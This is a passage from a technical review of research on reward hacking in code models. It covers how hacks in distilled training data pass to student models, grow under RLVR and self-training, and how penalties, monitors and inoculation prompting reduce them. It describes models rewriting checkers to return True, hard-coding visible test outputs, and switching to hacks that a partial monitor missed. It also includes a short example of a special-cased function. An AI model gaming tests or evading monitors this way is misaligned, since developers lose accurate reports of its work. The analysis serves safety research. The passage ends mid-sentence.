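Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks is what matters. In contrast, a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can corrupt a model whatever the size of the dataset. The fixed-size test can't distinguish between these explanations, because doubling the proportion of hacks in a set of 2,000 examples also doubles their number. Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% when trained on the full dataset, which had about 187 hacks, but reached about 80% on the smaller 5% set,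 which had only 100 hacks but a higher concentration of them. However, the full dataset also contained far more honest solutions, and training on those may be the real reason a low proportion is safer.

The Qwen2.5-3B result suggests the same thing. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hack rate of about 60% after RLVR with no SFT. If the fixed-size test used the same version of the model, SFT on 5% hacks and 95% honest solutions left it hacking much less than no SFT did. Honest demonstrations might protect a model by raising its honest solve rate, leaving fewer problems that it can pass only by hacking.

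The 10% and 20% arms need 200 and 400 hacks, but the filtered dataset contains only about 187, and Khalifa and colleagues don't explain where the others came from. If they duplicated existing hacks, these two arms tested the effect of repetition as well as contamination.

### Inherited hacks and self-discovered hacks

Khalifa and colleagues compared how two models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which needed SFT before it would hack, almost always rewrote the checker to return True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking during RLVR, did not change the checker. It changed the target in every hack, and in about 7% of hacks it also changed the input numbers.

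The 7B model's reasoning also resembles a teacher's summary. It has titled sections, and one trace includes the claim that "we can override the test suite itself" to guarantee a pass. The student seems to have learned to justify the exploit as well as to use it.

Later work with the same environment found matching patterns:

| Source | Model | SFT on o4-mini's traces | Main hack after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
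| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | rewrite the checker |
| Ward and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | yes | rewrite the checker |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | no | change the target |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | no | change the target |

Khalifa and colleagues infer that SFT teaches a specific way to cheat as well as a readiness to cheat. The table is consistent with that, but both entries without SFT are the same 3B model, and both entries with SFT are larger models. Changing the target requires the model to work out what its expression equals, while the override requires no arithmetic. Which cheat a model prefers might therefore depend on the model as much as on the data.

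The student studied by Ward and colleagues already used several hacks when RLVR began. It used a trivially passing checker in 2.0% of attempts, removed the rule against reusing numbers in 1.6%, and changed the problem in 0.8%. RLVR then made the trivially passing checker the dominant hack. SFT seems to have taught the student a few hacks, from which RLVR selected one.

### Transfer to ordinary programming problems

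Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models coding problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, because an inherited hack that only worked in an arithmetic game would be of little concern. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. An AI monitor, gpt-5-nano, read each solution with both sets of tests and flagged code that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to pass them.

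The models hacked there too, and RLVR on Countdown-Code increased the behaviour beyond what SFT had produced. When asked for a function called `sum_squares`, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second and 0 for anything else. This is special-casing, which neither of the Countdown-Code loopholes involves. A more general tendency to satisfy the test must have carried over, since the model adapted it to a setting where it had to write a function.

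The measured strength of the tendency depends on the monitor's accuracy. The monitor's raw agreement with human annotators, given earlier as a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, was 75% to 96% on HumanEval and 88% to 97% on LeetCode. That is accurate enough to detect a large increase in hacking, but not to rank models that differ by a few points.

The transfer was also far from complete, with a hack share of 10% to 14% on LeetCode compared with over 96% on the original task. The new problems kept much of the original format, including two files to return and a statement in the prompt that only a passing test earns a reward. A model that had learned to associate this format with cheating might cheat less on problems in other formats.

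### Removing, penalising and forbidding hacks

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies besides cleaning the data. They tested them on students that had already trained on the contaminated traces:

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hacks before SFT | near zero | about 0.78 |
| Reduce the reward for hacks during RLVR | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
| Mildly worded prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | settles at 40% to 50% |
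| Strict prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | near zero at test time | drops early, then recovers to about the level of the mild prohibition |

The strict prompt banned any change to the checker and warned that attempting one would invalidate the solution. This suppressed hacking, but the model also stopped solving problems. A low hack rate is therefore a poor measure of success on its own.

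Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. During RLVR, the developer adds text to the prompt that describes the loophole and how to exploit it, then removes this text after training. The developer hopes the model will associate cheating with the instruction and not cheat without it. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the hacking rate was near 100% during training, and hacking almost disappeared when the instruction was removed. Ward and colleagues had less success in Countdown-Code, where their strongest inoculation prompt reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

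**Reward penalties.** Khalifa and colleagues recommend penalties rather than the prompts, because penalties preserve the model's honest performance. Their penalty p lowers the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, and they tried values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A caught hack therefore still received at least 0.25, more than the 0 for an honest failure.

With GRPO's usual normalisation, cutting the hacks' reward to 0.25 doesn't change the advantage in a group that contains only hacks and failures, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. The penalty therefore has no effect on a problem that the student never solves honestly. It can only help where some honest solution outscores the hack. This may be part of why hacking fell below 20% without disappearing.

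Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack a lower reward than a failure. In their version of Countdown-Code, a pass earned 1.2, a well-formed failure 0.2 and a caught hack −0.8. In a group where every pass is a hack, this penalty discourages hacking exactly as strongly as the reward for passing would have encouraged it. They also assumed that a reliable check is too resource-intensive to run on every response, so they ran it first on the groups with the fewest passes, where training reinforces hacks most strongly. Checking 28% of the passing responses this way reduced hacking from about 25% to near zero. Final held-out accuracy was within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every pass.

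All these penalties rely on a check that recognises every kind of hack it encounters. Ward and colleagues tried a monitor that caught trivial checkers but missed other hacks. The student stopped using trivial checkers entirely and learned to remove the rule against reusing numbers instead, which it did on about 26% of its attempts. The monitor would have shown a developer a hack rate of zero.

Their alternative, called GRAFT, does not change the reward. They add two sets of new parameters to the model, and when the monitor flags a response, the training update changes only one set, which they delete after training. Before the deletion, the model produced trivial checkers in up to 38% of its attempts. After it, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and on a version of the task without loopholes, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before RLVR. They also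 tried the method during distillation, training Qwen3-32B on frontier models' long coding runs, which included hacks. The student never hacked, even under prompts meant to provoke hacking, and solved as many tasks as a student trained on perfectly filtered data.

*Right in the Right Way* reports another option for contaminated demonstrations, called VARL. It adds a second model that learns to tell the student's outputs from the demonstrations, and it rewards the student for outputs that resemble the demonstrations. Accuracy came close to that of training on the true reward, with minimal hacking. The paper suggests that once hacks become much more common in the student's outputs than in the demonstrations, the second model starts to treat a hack as a sign that the output came from the student. That would work when 10% of the demonstrations are hacks, but presumably not when most of them are.

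**Removing the hacks before SFT** looks like the best remedy here by a wide margin. It removes only about 1.2% of the examples, none of which contained an honest solution, and the developer doesn't have to anticipate what RLVR will do. But Khalifa and colleagues could find all the hacks because Countdown-Code has an exact true reward. Real coding datasets have no such reward, and an imperfect detector would leave some hacks behind. If it caught 90% of them, about 19 would remain, or 0.12% of the data. The experiment didn't include any proportion of hacks between zero and 1.2%, so we don't know whether 19 would be enough to teach the model to cheat.

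There is some evidence that deleting a fraction of the hacks can be useless when hacks are common. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on a half-and-half mixture of 605 hacks and harmless examples. Deleting 151 of the hacks left the model's hacking score unchanged, whereas replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it by an estimated 21 points on a 100-point scale. Even if every hack is removed, a student may still pick up related traits from solutions that aren't hacks, according to the discussion in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*.

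### Limits of the experiment

Countdown-Code makes cheating unusually easy. The model returns its own checker, the grader runs it, and a single line is enough to pass. A developer could close both loopholes by running a protected copy of the tests on the original inputs. Each hack also takes only one response, whereas a coding agent might need many steps to find and use an exploit. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often a student would inherit a hack that is harder to carry out.

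SFT and RLVR also used the same task, so the students learned an exploit and then trained on problems where it would work. In a real pipeline, the teacher's hacks might come from one set of repositories and the RLVR tasks from another, with different test files and permissions. The HumanEval and LeetCode results suggest that some of the tendency would carry over, but Khalifa and colleagues measured this carryover after RLVR had strengthened the tendency.

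All the contaminated data came from one teacher, and the students whose results stand out belong to two families, Qwen and Llama. Model families can differ a lot in what they learn from such data. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models fine-tuned on known exploits got better at unseen exploits only when explicitly asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models improved without being asked.

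Khalifa and colleagues also don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, call multiple seeds critical for judging remedies, and the collapses Ward and colleagues saw in two of three runs support this. The main result probably holds, since a jump from near zero to over 96% appeared in two models and Ward and colleagues found a similar jump. Smaller differences, such as 40% versus 45% in the fixed-size test, could easily be noise.

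Contaminated SFT data is also only one way that models learn to hack. Two of the eight models learned to hack without it, and Wong, Engels and Nanda deliberately built an environment where this happens. A student trained on clean data may still learn to cheat if the RLVR environment rewards cheating.

### Choosing a teacher

The low hack share in Countdown-Code says more about the difficulty of the task than about o4-mini's honesty. Let a be the fraction of problems that a teacher solves honestly, and r the fraction of the remaining problems on which it passes by cheating. The hack share among its passing solutions is then

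$$\text{hack share} = \frac{(1-a)\,r}{a + (1-a)\,r}$$

With a = 0.96 and r = 0.32, roughly o4-mini's values here, this gives about 1.3%. If o4-mini kept cheating on a third of the problems it couldn't solve, the share would rise to 7% on a problem set where it solved 80% honestly, and to 24% where it solved half. It could behave differently on harder tasks.

A stronger teacher helps by raising a, but r can matter more. On the same problems, a teacher that solves 90% and cheats on 32% of the rest produces a dataset in which 3.4% of solutions are hacks. A weaker teacher that solves 80% but cheats on only 2% of the rest produces one with 0.5% hacks. The second dataset covers fewer problems but is probably still the better starting point for RLVR.

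Published hack rates give only a rough idea of r. The Gray Swan rates mentioned earlier vary enough to show that the choice of teacher can make a large difference, but those scenarios may have little in common with a developer's own tasks. A model's reputation isn't a safe guide either. In 2025, a developer would have wanted models like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as teachers, yet *EvilGenie* observed explicit hacking when they ran in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, respectively.

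Measuring r directly would be more useful. A developer could run each candidate teacher on a few hundred tasks that it usually fails, or on tasks made impossible as in ImpossibleBench, and read the solutions that pass. The same trial could show whether the teacher cheats less when it can stop and flag a task as faulty. That option made GPT-5 and o3 cheat far less in ImpossibleBench, but o4-mini didn't have it in Countdown-Code, where the prompt offered only a reward for a passing test. Adding the option would lose a dataset builder almost no usable data, because the filter discards abandoned attempts anyway.

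## What supervised training on hacks does before any reinforcement learning

The Countdown-Code students rarely hacked after SFT alone, but some had learned enough for RLVR to elicit the habit. A hack in the training data can teach a student how to carry out the exploit and also make it willing to do so when nobody has asked. Most code models could write a program that returns a fixed answer if a user asked for one, and that ability alone does little harm.

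Researchers can separate a model's ability to exploit tests from its readiness to do so by giving it the same problems with and without an instruction to look for exploits. The exploit rate with the instruction mostly reflects ability, while the rate without it also depends on readiness.

### Exploits that the student never saw in training

EleutherAI built a problem set called djinn for this kind of experiment. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploitable checker, each with a different exploit, plus a secure checker for comparison. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. A harder one is for the submitted code to change its inputs to a case with a known answer, which works because the checker computes the expected outputs from those same inputs. Each problem description contains a hint about the exploit, usually disguised as a specification, log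 or error message.

EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, for ten passes through the data, and then tested them on the other 13 types. The approximate exploit rates were these:

| Model after fine-tuning | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35% | 25% |

A developer who tested the two models only with the instruction would have seen no difference between them.

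The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions, such as replacing part of the program with a mock, which both models did only after fine-tuning. The rates may include some honest mistakes, because one of the 26 weaknesses is a lack of tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored well on that weakness by attempting real solutions that failed on edge cases.

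In later work on early warnings of hacking, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on more djinn problems, and the rate at which it used exploits without being asked rose from 0.03% to 61%. The write-up describes the tested exploit types as new to the model, although one line of its methods lists the test split as the training data. The share of successful exploits whose reasoning contained no word such as "exploit" or "cheat" fell from 62.5% of 56 at an early checkpoint to 16.7% of 192 at a later one. The first exploits looked accidental, and deliberate ones became common only with more training.

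Models seem to learn much less from reading about exploits than from practising them. In August 2026, EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, nearly 3,000 of them about djinn's exploits, and then on ordinary conversations. When asked to hack and told about the checker's weakness, it hacked in 2.1% of attempts, against 0.9% for the original. The model card describes the training as "a multiplier on an existing repertoire", and the model's exploits fell mainly into the same three types that the original already used.

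The model's honest solve rate fell from 15.3% to 7.9%. If no solution counted as both honest and an exploit, exploits made up about 21% of its passing solutions, compared with 6% for the original model. Roughly half of the increase in the odds that a passing solution was an exploit came from the model solving fewer problems honestly. Under GRPO, the model moved to near-total exploitation within tens of steps when problems with those three exploit types were common, but not when they were rare.

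### Training on special-cased programs

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the kind of hack that a pass-only filter is most likely to let through. They took problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and showed the model one test for each. A script then extracted the expected output from the test and wrote a function that returned exactly that. A made-up example in the same style would be:

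```python
# Problem: return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n.
# Test: assert triangular(4) == 10

def triangular(n):
    return 10
```

They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B, which had no instruction tuning, on datasets in which 100%, 50% or none of the solutions were hacks like this. The main results average five training runs. On problems outside the training set, they counted a program as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible test. An honest but wrong program could therefore count as a hack, so the change in the hack rate is more informative than the rate itself.

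The hacks carried over to new problems. When the prompt did not mention hacking, the model trained only on hacks still often special-cased the visible test. The correct return value differed each time, so the model must have learned the general method of copying the answer from the test.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers and colleagues used this setting to test inoculation prompting during SFT, not during RLVR as in the Countdown-Code experiments. Their version works as follows:

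1. Name the unwanted behaviour, here special-casing.
2. Write an instruction that requests it, such as a demand that the code "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs".
3. Add the instruction to the training prompts and leave the solutions unchanged.
4. Run ordinary SFT on the modified examples.
5. Remove the instruction when using the model, and optionally ask for a general solution instead.

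The instruction changes the prompt x, and so changes the probability p that the model gives to each token of the hack. Training on a token with the SFT loss pushes up the model's score for it in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives a token of a hard-coded answer a probability of 0.02 under the ordinary prompt, the push is proportional to 0.98. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is proportional to only 0.1, so the model learns less from the example.

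Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose essentially this explanation: the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

On the special-cased programs, inoculation reduced hacking and increased correct solutions compared with training on the same data under the ordinary prompt. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training, although every solution in the data was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow the task format. On the half-and-half mixture, the model solved more problems than before training with all four instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

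This explanation doesn't fully fit the results for the original Qwen2-7B. None of the instructions made it hack before training, presumably because a base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, yet training with them still protected it. The model may have learned to link the instruction to the hacks during training. Inoculation would then work partly by teaching the student to hack when it sees the instruction, rather than by making the hacks unsurprising from the start.

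A student trained with inoculation may still know how to hack. When asked to special-case, an inoculated Qwen2.5-7B did so more than one trained without inoculation, though Qwen2-7B and Mixtral showed no significant difference. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, after inoculated training on insecure code, still misbehaved on questions unrelated to code when given some harmless system prompts.

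For a code model, the risk would be an RLVR prompt that resembles the inoculation instruction. One of these instructions told the model that "you are being judged based on whether your code makes the test below pass". A developer could easily write something similar for RLVR without meaning to encourage hacks, as the Countdown-Code prompt shows. Such a prompt might bring back special-casing, which RLVR would then reward.

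### School of Reward Hacks

Inoculation also depends on requesting the right behaviour. Tan and colleagues tried it on School of Reward Hacks, Taylor and colleagues' dataset of examples that exploit flawed grading on tasks that look harmless. Models trained on it can become broadly misaligned, meaning they also give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Training on similar data without the hacks did not have this effect.

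Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the prompt at test time, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers but still hacked, probably because the prompt had asked for malice in general and not for reward hacking. A developer who checked only for hostile answers would have missed the hacking.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on mixtures of the hacking dataset and ordinary instruction data, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% hacks. They then monitored each model for reward hacking by reading its internal activations as it generated text. The monitor's average score rose with the proportion of hacks in all three model families. The rise was almost steady in Llama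 and Falcon but levelled off in Qwen at the higher proportions.

These scores come from a monitor trained to distinguish a model trained entirely on hacks from one trained on none, so they may also reflect other differences between the two datasets, such as writing style. The monitor broadly agreed with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the 5% models (1 is perfect agreement). The results make it plausible that 5% contamination has some effect before any reinforcement learning, but they don't measure how often the models hacked.

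### Why a few examples might be enough

One possible reason is that the same hack works on many problems. A line that makes the checker return True is the same every time, so the student gets more practice at writing it than at writing any one honest solution, which must be different for each problem. In Countdown-Code, the student made five passes over about 187 hacks, so it saw more than 900 examples of hacking, many of which probably used nearly the same few lines.

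Qwen models may have learned to hack so readily in Countdown-Code because they could reuse the same override on every problem. Each djinn test problem required a new exploit, which could explain why Qwen models rarely used unseen exploits there unless asked. Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because GPT-OSS-20B, without being asked, used types of exploits that were absent from its training examples.

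*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the role of repetition directly, although mainly for reinforcement learning. A tiny model was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one designated wrong answer per problem. The number of accepted errors was the same in every run, but in some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one. An initial supervised stage devoted 3% of its training target to these wrong answers, so the model could already produce them when reinforcement learning began.

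Before RLVR, the hack share averaged about 13% across the problems. During RLVR, it fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and ended at 16% when all the problems shared one. The 16% figure is uncertain because individual runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. But with a larger learning rate, the hack share rose by about 60 percentage points when the problems shared a wrong answer and still fell when they didn't. Sharing a wrong answer made no difference when each problem had its own copy of the model, so that learning on one problem could not affect another.

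The mechanism depends on the checker's rejections. A problem that accepts the wrong answer pushes its probability up everywhere in the shared model, and a problem that rejects it pushes it down. To a first approximation,

$$\text{push from shared learning} \propto u_{\text{eff}} - \bar{V}$$

Here u_eff is roughly the share of the model's probability for the wrong answer that falls on problems accepting it, and V̄ is the overall pass rate. The formula leaves out other effects of similar size, so it can't reliably predict the final level of hacking.

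SFT on accepted solutions includes no rejected attempts, so nothing in the data marks a hack as wrong. An honest example can make a hack less likely, but only by making other solutions more likely. The finding that RLVR suppresses rare, problem-specific hacks therefore doesn't carry over to SFT.

In supervised training, Li, Pandey and Chen showed a model one wrong answer shared across problems and other wrong answers specific to each problem, in equal proportion. The model gave the shared answer a probability of about 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for the others, so a repeated answer was slightly easier to learn from supervised examples alone. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers. It is an open question whether a code model learns a repeated override in the same way.

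### From datasets full of hacks to accidental contamination

Most of these experiments used far more hacks than a pass-only filter would normally let through:

| Training data | Proportion of hacks |
|---|---|
| djinn | 100% |
| Special-cased MBPP solutions | 100% or 50% |
| School of Reward Hacks mixed with ordinary data | 5% to 100% |
| Countdown-Code | 1.2% |

The djinn result shows that SFT alone can make a model ready to use exploits it has never seen. It is also a good reason to expect model families to differ. The 25% rate is weak evidence about a dataset with 1% hacks, where honest solutions dominate the training. In Countdown-Code, even Qwen3-8B hacked on only 3% of HumanEval problems after SFT, and on 17% after RLVR. Datasets full of hacks also can't teach a student to cheat mainly when it is stuck, as o4-mini's traces may have done.

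Inoculation is harder to extrapolate. Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of it:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

T_before is the original model's hack rate under an ordinary prompt, T_prompted is its hack rate with the inoculation instruction, and T* is the hack rate in the training data. The factor k is the fraction of the change from T_prompted to T* that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose T_before is 2%, T_prompted is 90%, k is 1, and all the training solutions are hacks. Training with the instruction then raises the hack rate by 10 points, from 90% to 100%, so the predicted rate under an ordinary prompt also rises by 10 points, from 2% to 12%. Without the instruction, the predicted rate after training is 100%.

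If only 1.2% are hacks, the predicted rate falls below zero, which is impossible, but the direction makes sense. Nearly every example would pair a request to special-case with an honest solution, so the student would mostly learn to ignore the request. This might reduce hacking further but make the model somewhat worse at following instructions. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a dataset with no hacks, they found no significant loss of performance on the coding task, and Qwen2-7B followed general instructions as well as before. However, instruction-following declined after similar training on Reddit replies.

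Adding the instruction to a lightly contaminated dataset therefore looks fairly safe, and the developer doesn't have to find the hacks first. But Wichers and colleagues didn't test a mixture with only a few hacks, or study their students during RLVR, the stage where nearly all the hacking in Countdown-Code appeared.

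## Self-training in repeated rounds

A model that trains on its own accepted solutions also writes the next batch of candidates. If it learned to hack from the first batch, a larger share of the second batch will be hacks before the filter runs, and the filter may raise that share again.

In each round of expert iteration, the developer samples solutions, keeps those that pass the tests, and fine-tunes either the current model or the original one on them. The developer then samples from the fine-tuned model in the next round.

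*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied this kind of loop to PaLM 2 models, drawing 64 samples for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. It was already an open question then how many rounds a developer could run before the model overfitted its training problems.

### How the odds of a hack compound

As in the one-round formula, passing hacks make up hq of all samples and passing honest solutions (1 − h)s. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted solution is a hack. Now suppose that the student, once trained, hacks exactly as often as hacks occur in its training data. The hack rates before and after round t are then related by

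$$\frac{h_{t+1}}{1-h_{t+1}} = \frac{h_t}{1-h_t}\cdot\frac{q}{s}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a hack by q/s. With h = 0.02, q = 0.9 and a hard set of problems where s = 0.05, the factor is 18:

| Round | Sampler's hack rate | Pass rate | Honest passes per 1,000 samples | Hack share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | 37 | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 79% | 7 | 99% |

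On easy problems with s = 0.8, the factor is only 1.125. The hack share is about 6% after ten rounds and would take 33 rounds to reach half.

In the table, the pass rate rises from 7% to 79% while the number of honest solutions falls by a factor of seven. A developer who saw only the pass rate could easily mistake this for rapid learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model is repeatedly retrained only on samples selected by reward, the expected reward rises and its variance vanishes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves convergence, assuming the initial model has some chance of producing an output with the maximum reward. When the reward is a passing test, hacks and honest solutions both earn the maximum, so these results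 don't determine which will dominate.

The update rule assumes that the student carries hacking over to new problems as a strategy. It would fail for a student that reproduced its training data perfectly and was given the same problems again. That student would write only programs that had already passed, so the second filter would remove nothing and the share would stay at 27%. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes a filter as reweighting, which multiplies each program's probability by its chance of acceptance and then rescales the results. A fixed test suite either always or never accepts a given program, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

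The odds therefore keep multiplying only if the student learns how often to hack but gets no better at solving fresh problems honestly, which is a pessimistic assumption. Real students also don't exactly match the hack rate in their data. Ward and colleagues measured a hack rate of 4.7% after SFT on data with 1.2% hacks.

### When the honest solve rate rises

If s changes from round to round, the total growth is the product of each round's q/s. Suppose s rises with training and is 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in five successive rounds. The hack share after each round is then 27%, 62%, 79%, 85% and 86%. Growth slows a lot, but most of the increase happens in the first two rounds, before the model has become good at the task.

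The share of hacks falls only once s is greater than q, and even then it may fall slowly. If s reached 0.95 after the fifth round and q stayed at 0.9, it would take another 34 rounds for hacks to fall to half of the accepted solutions. Lowering q works faster, which is a reason to improve the tests before the loop starts, as *GenX* (2024) did by generating new tests over several rounds.

It is also doubtful that s would rise much on hard problems, where a rise matters most. Hacks soon make up most of the accepted solutions to these problems, and a program that just returns the expected values doesn't show how to solve the problem. Any improvement would have to come from training on the easier problems.

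### When problems differ

A real problem set mixes easy and hard problems, so the result depends on whether the student learns to hack everywhere or only on the kind of problem where the hacks occurred. Take the imaginary set of 1,000 problems from before, with ten attempts each, in which 600 have an honest solve rate of 0.8 and the other 400 have rates of 0.05 or less. These are the hack shares of the accepted data:

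| What the student learns | Solutions kept | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hack rate for all problems | every pass | 3.6% | 6.4% | 11% |
| One hack rate for all problems | one pass per problem | 9.8% | 33% | 58% |
| A separate rate for each difficulty | every pass | 3.6% | 30% | 43% |
| A separate rate for each difficulty | one pass per problem | 9.8% | 38% | 42% |

If the student learns to hack only when a problem is hard, nearly all solutions to hard problems become hacks almost immediately. The share of hacks then nearly stops growing, because the student keeps solving easy problems without hacking for many rounds. The 30% figure is probably too high, since it depends on the student learning to hack every unsolvable problem from about 18 examples.

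If the student learns one general rate of test-gaming, the share of gamed solutions grows more slowly but can reach 100%, eventually including those for easy problems. In this case, capping solutions per problem makes the gaming much worse because it removes honest solutions that were keeping the rate down. Developers who use a cap may want to check the hard problems by hand.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give some direct evidence that rare passes are less trustworthy. They studied repeated rounds of preference training on mathematics, where a verifier selects the solutions to prefer. Human experts rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions. Among those that had taken the model two attempts, 28% were wrong, compared with 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave error rates of only 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% for the same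 three groups, so a developer who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the contamination.

These are wrong solutions of any kind, not specifically hacks, but the consequence for sampling is similar. When Rao and colleagues increased the attempts per problem from 2 to 16, Llama-3.1-8B received three times as many training pairs, yet its average score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses, although they also argue that training on very unlikely solutions is harmful even when the solutions are correct.

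### When developers add old data or restart from the base model

Clean data can reverse the growth if there is enough of it. Suppose a fraction m of every training set consists of solutions without hacks, perhaps written by people. While hacks are rare, the odds now grow by a factor of (1 − m)q/s per round, so hacks die out when

$$m > 1 - \frac{s}{q}$$

On the easy problems (s = 0.8), 11% clean data is enough, but the hard ones (s = 0.05) require more than 94%. With half clean data, the student's hack rate on the hard problems levels off at 47%, and 94% of its accepted solutions are hacks.

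Mixing in the model's own accepted solutions from earlier rounds is much less useful, because they contain hacks too. In the hard case, pooling the first two rounds gives a hack share of 75%, versus 87% for the second round alone. Hacks have made passing easier, so the second round contributes about four times as many solutions as the first, which pulls the pool's hack share closer to the second round's.

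Restarting from the base model in every round, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR, doesn't remove the hacks from the data. If the student fully matches its training data, the starting point makes no difference. A restart helps when fine-tuning changes the model only part of the way. Suppose each round moves the student halfway from its starting hack rate to the rate in the data:

| Student's hack rate, s = 0.05 | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
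|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the latest model | 14% | 45% | 69% | 100% |
| Restart from the base model | 14% | 39% | 47% | 48% |

On the easy problems, restarting from the base model each round holds the hack rate at about 2.3% indefinitely. This has much the same effect as clean data, because the base model's low hack rate brings the student's rate back down each time.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that restarting from the base model was the most robust choice, though it somewhat limited how much training could improve the model. That work used learned reward models and retrained them between rounds, so its results are only loosely comparable with those from a fixed test suite.

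### Filtered SFT compared with RLVR

Expert iteration and RLVR both reinforce any solution that passes, as STaR's link to the policy gradient suggests. An identity in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that if a developer sampled fresh solutions, kept every one that passed and took one tiny SFT step, the expected change would point in the same direction as a plain policy-gradient step.

In practice the methods soon diverge, because filtered SFT never trains on failures, whereas GRPO gives each failure in a mixed group a negative advantage, including hacks that fail their tests. If an exploit works on one problem and fails on most others, SFT would train on the one success, while GRPO can suppress the exploit, as in the toy experiments by Li, Pandey and Chen.

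GRPO and filtered SFT also weight problems differently. If one of eight GRPO responses passes, its advantage is 2.47. If seven pass, their advantages also add up to 2.47, and if all eight pass, the total is zero. Filtered SFT that keeps every pass gives these three problems weights of 1, 7 and 8. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on a hack that is the only passing response to a hard problem, but it stops reinforcing hacks on a problem once every response passes, while expert iteration keeps training on them in every round.

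The size of the steps may matter most. Consider a model that can only choose between hacking, which passes with probability q, and an honest attempt, which passes with probability s. Its expected reward is hq + (1 − h)s, and under plain policy-gradient training the log-odds of a hack grow at a rate proportional to

$$h(1-h)(q-s)$$

Hacking grows if q is greater than s, as in expert iteration. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar condition for GRPO with an unreliable verifier. Bad responses become more common if the verifier accepts them at a higher rate than good ones, and less common if it accepts them at a lower rate.

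Under reinforcement learning, the hack rate h rises slowly at first because its rate of change contains the factor h(1 − h). With h = 0.02 and s = 0.05, the rate of change is about 0.017, and it is thirteen times higher when h reaches 0.5. One full round of expert iteration adds 2.89 to the log-odds of hacking, whatever the value of h. Reinforcement learning takes many small steps with fresh samples between them, so a developer can notice a rising hack rate and stop. In expert iteration, the hack rate can jump from 2% to 27% between two inspections.

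### When accepted errors grow under reinforcement learning

The two-choice example ignores that a real model can also learn to solve problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyzes the general case with gradient flow, which treats training as continuous movement along the exact gradient of the expected reward. The analysis models reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. It doesn't cover the large offline steps of filtered SFT, and it counts every wrong response the verifier accepts as a hack, including honest mistakes.

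Divide the responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let u be the gradient of the log-probability of that group, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the group more likely. Let φ be the share of errors among accepted responses. This share grows exactly when

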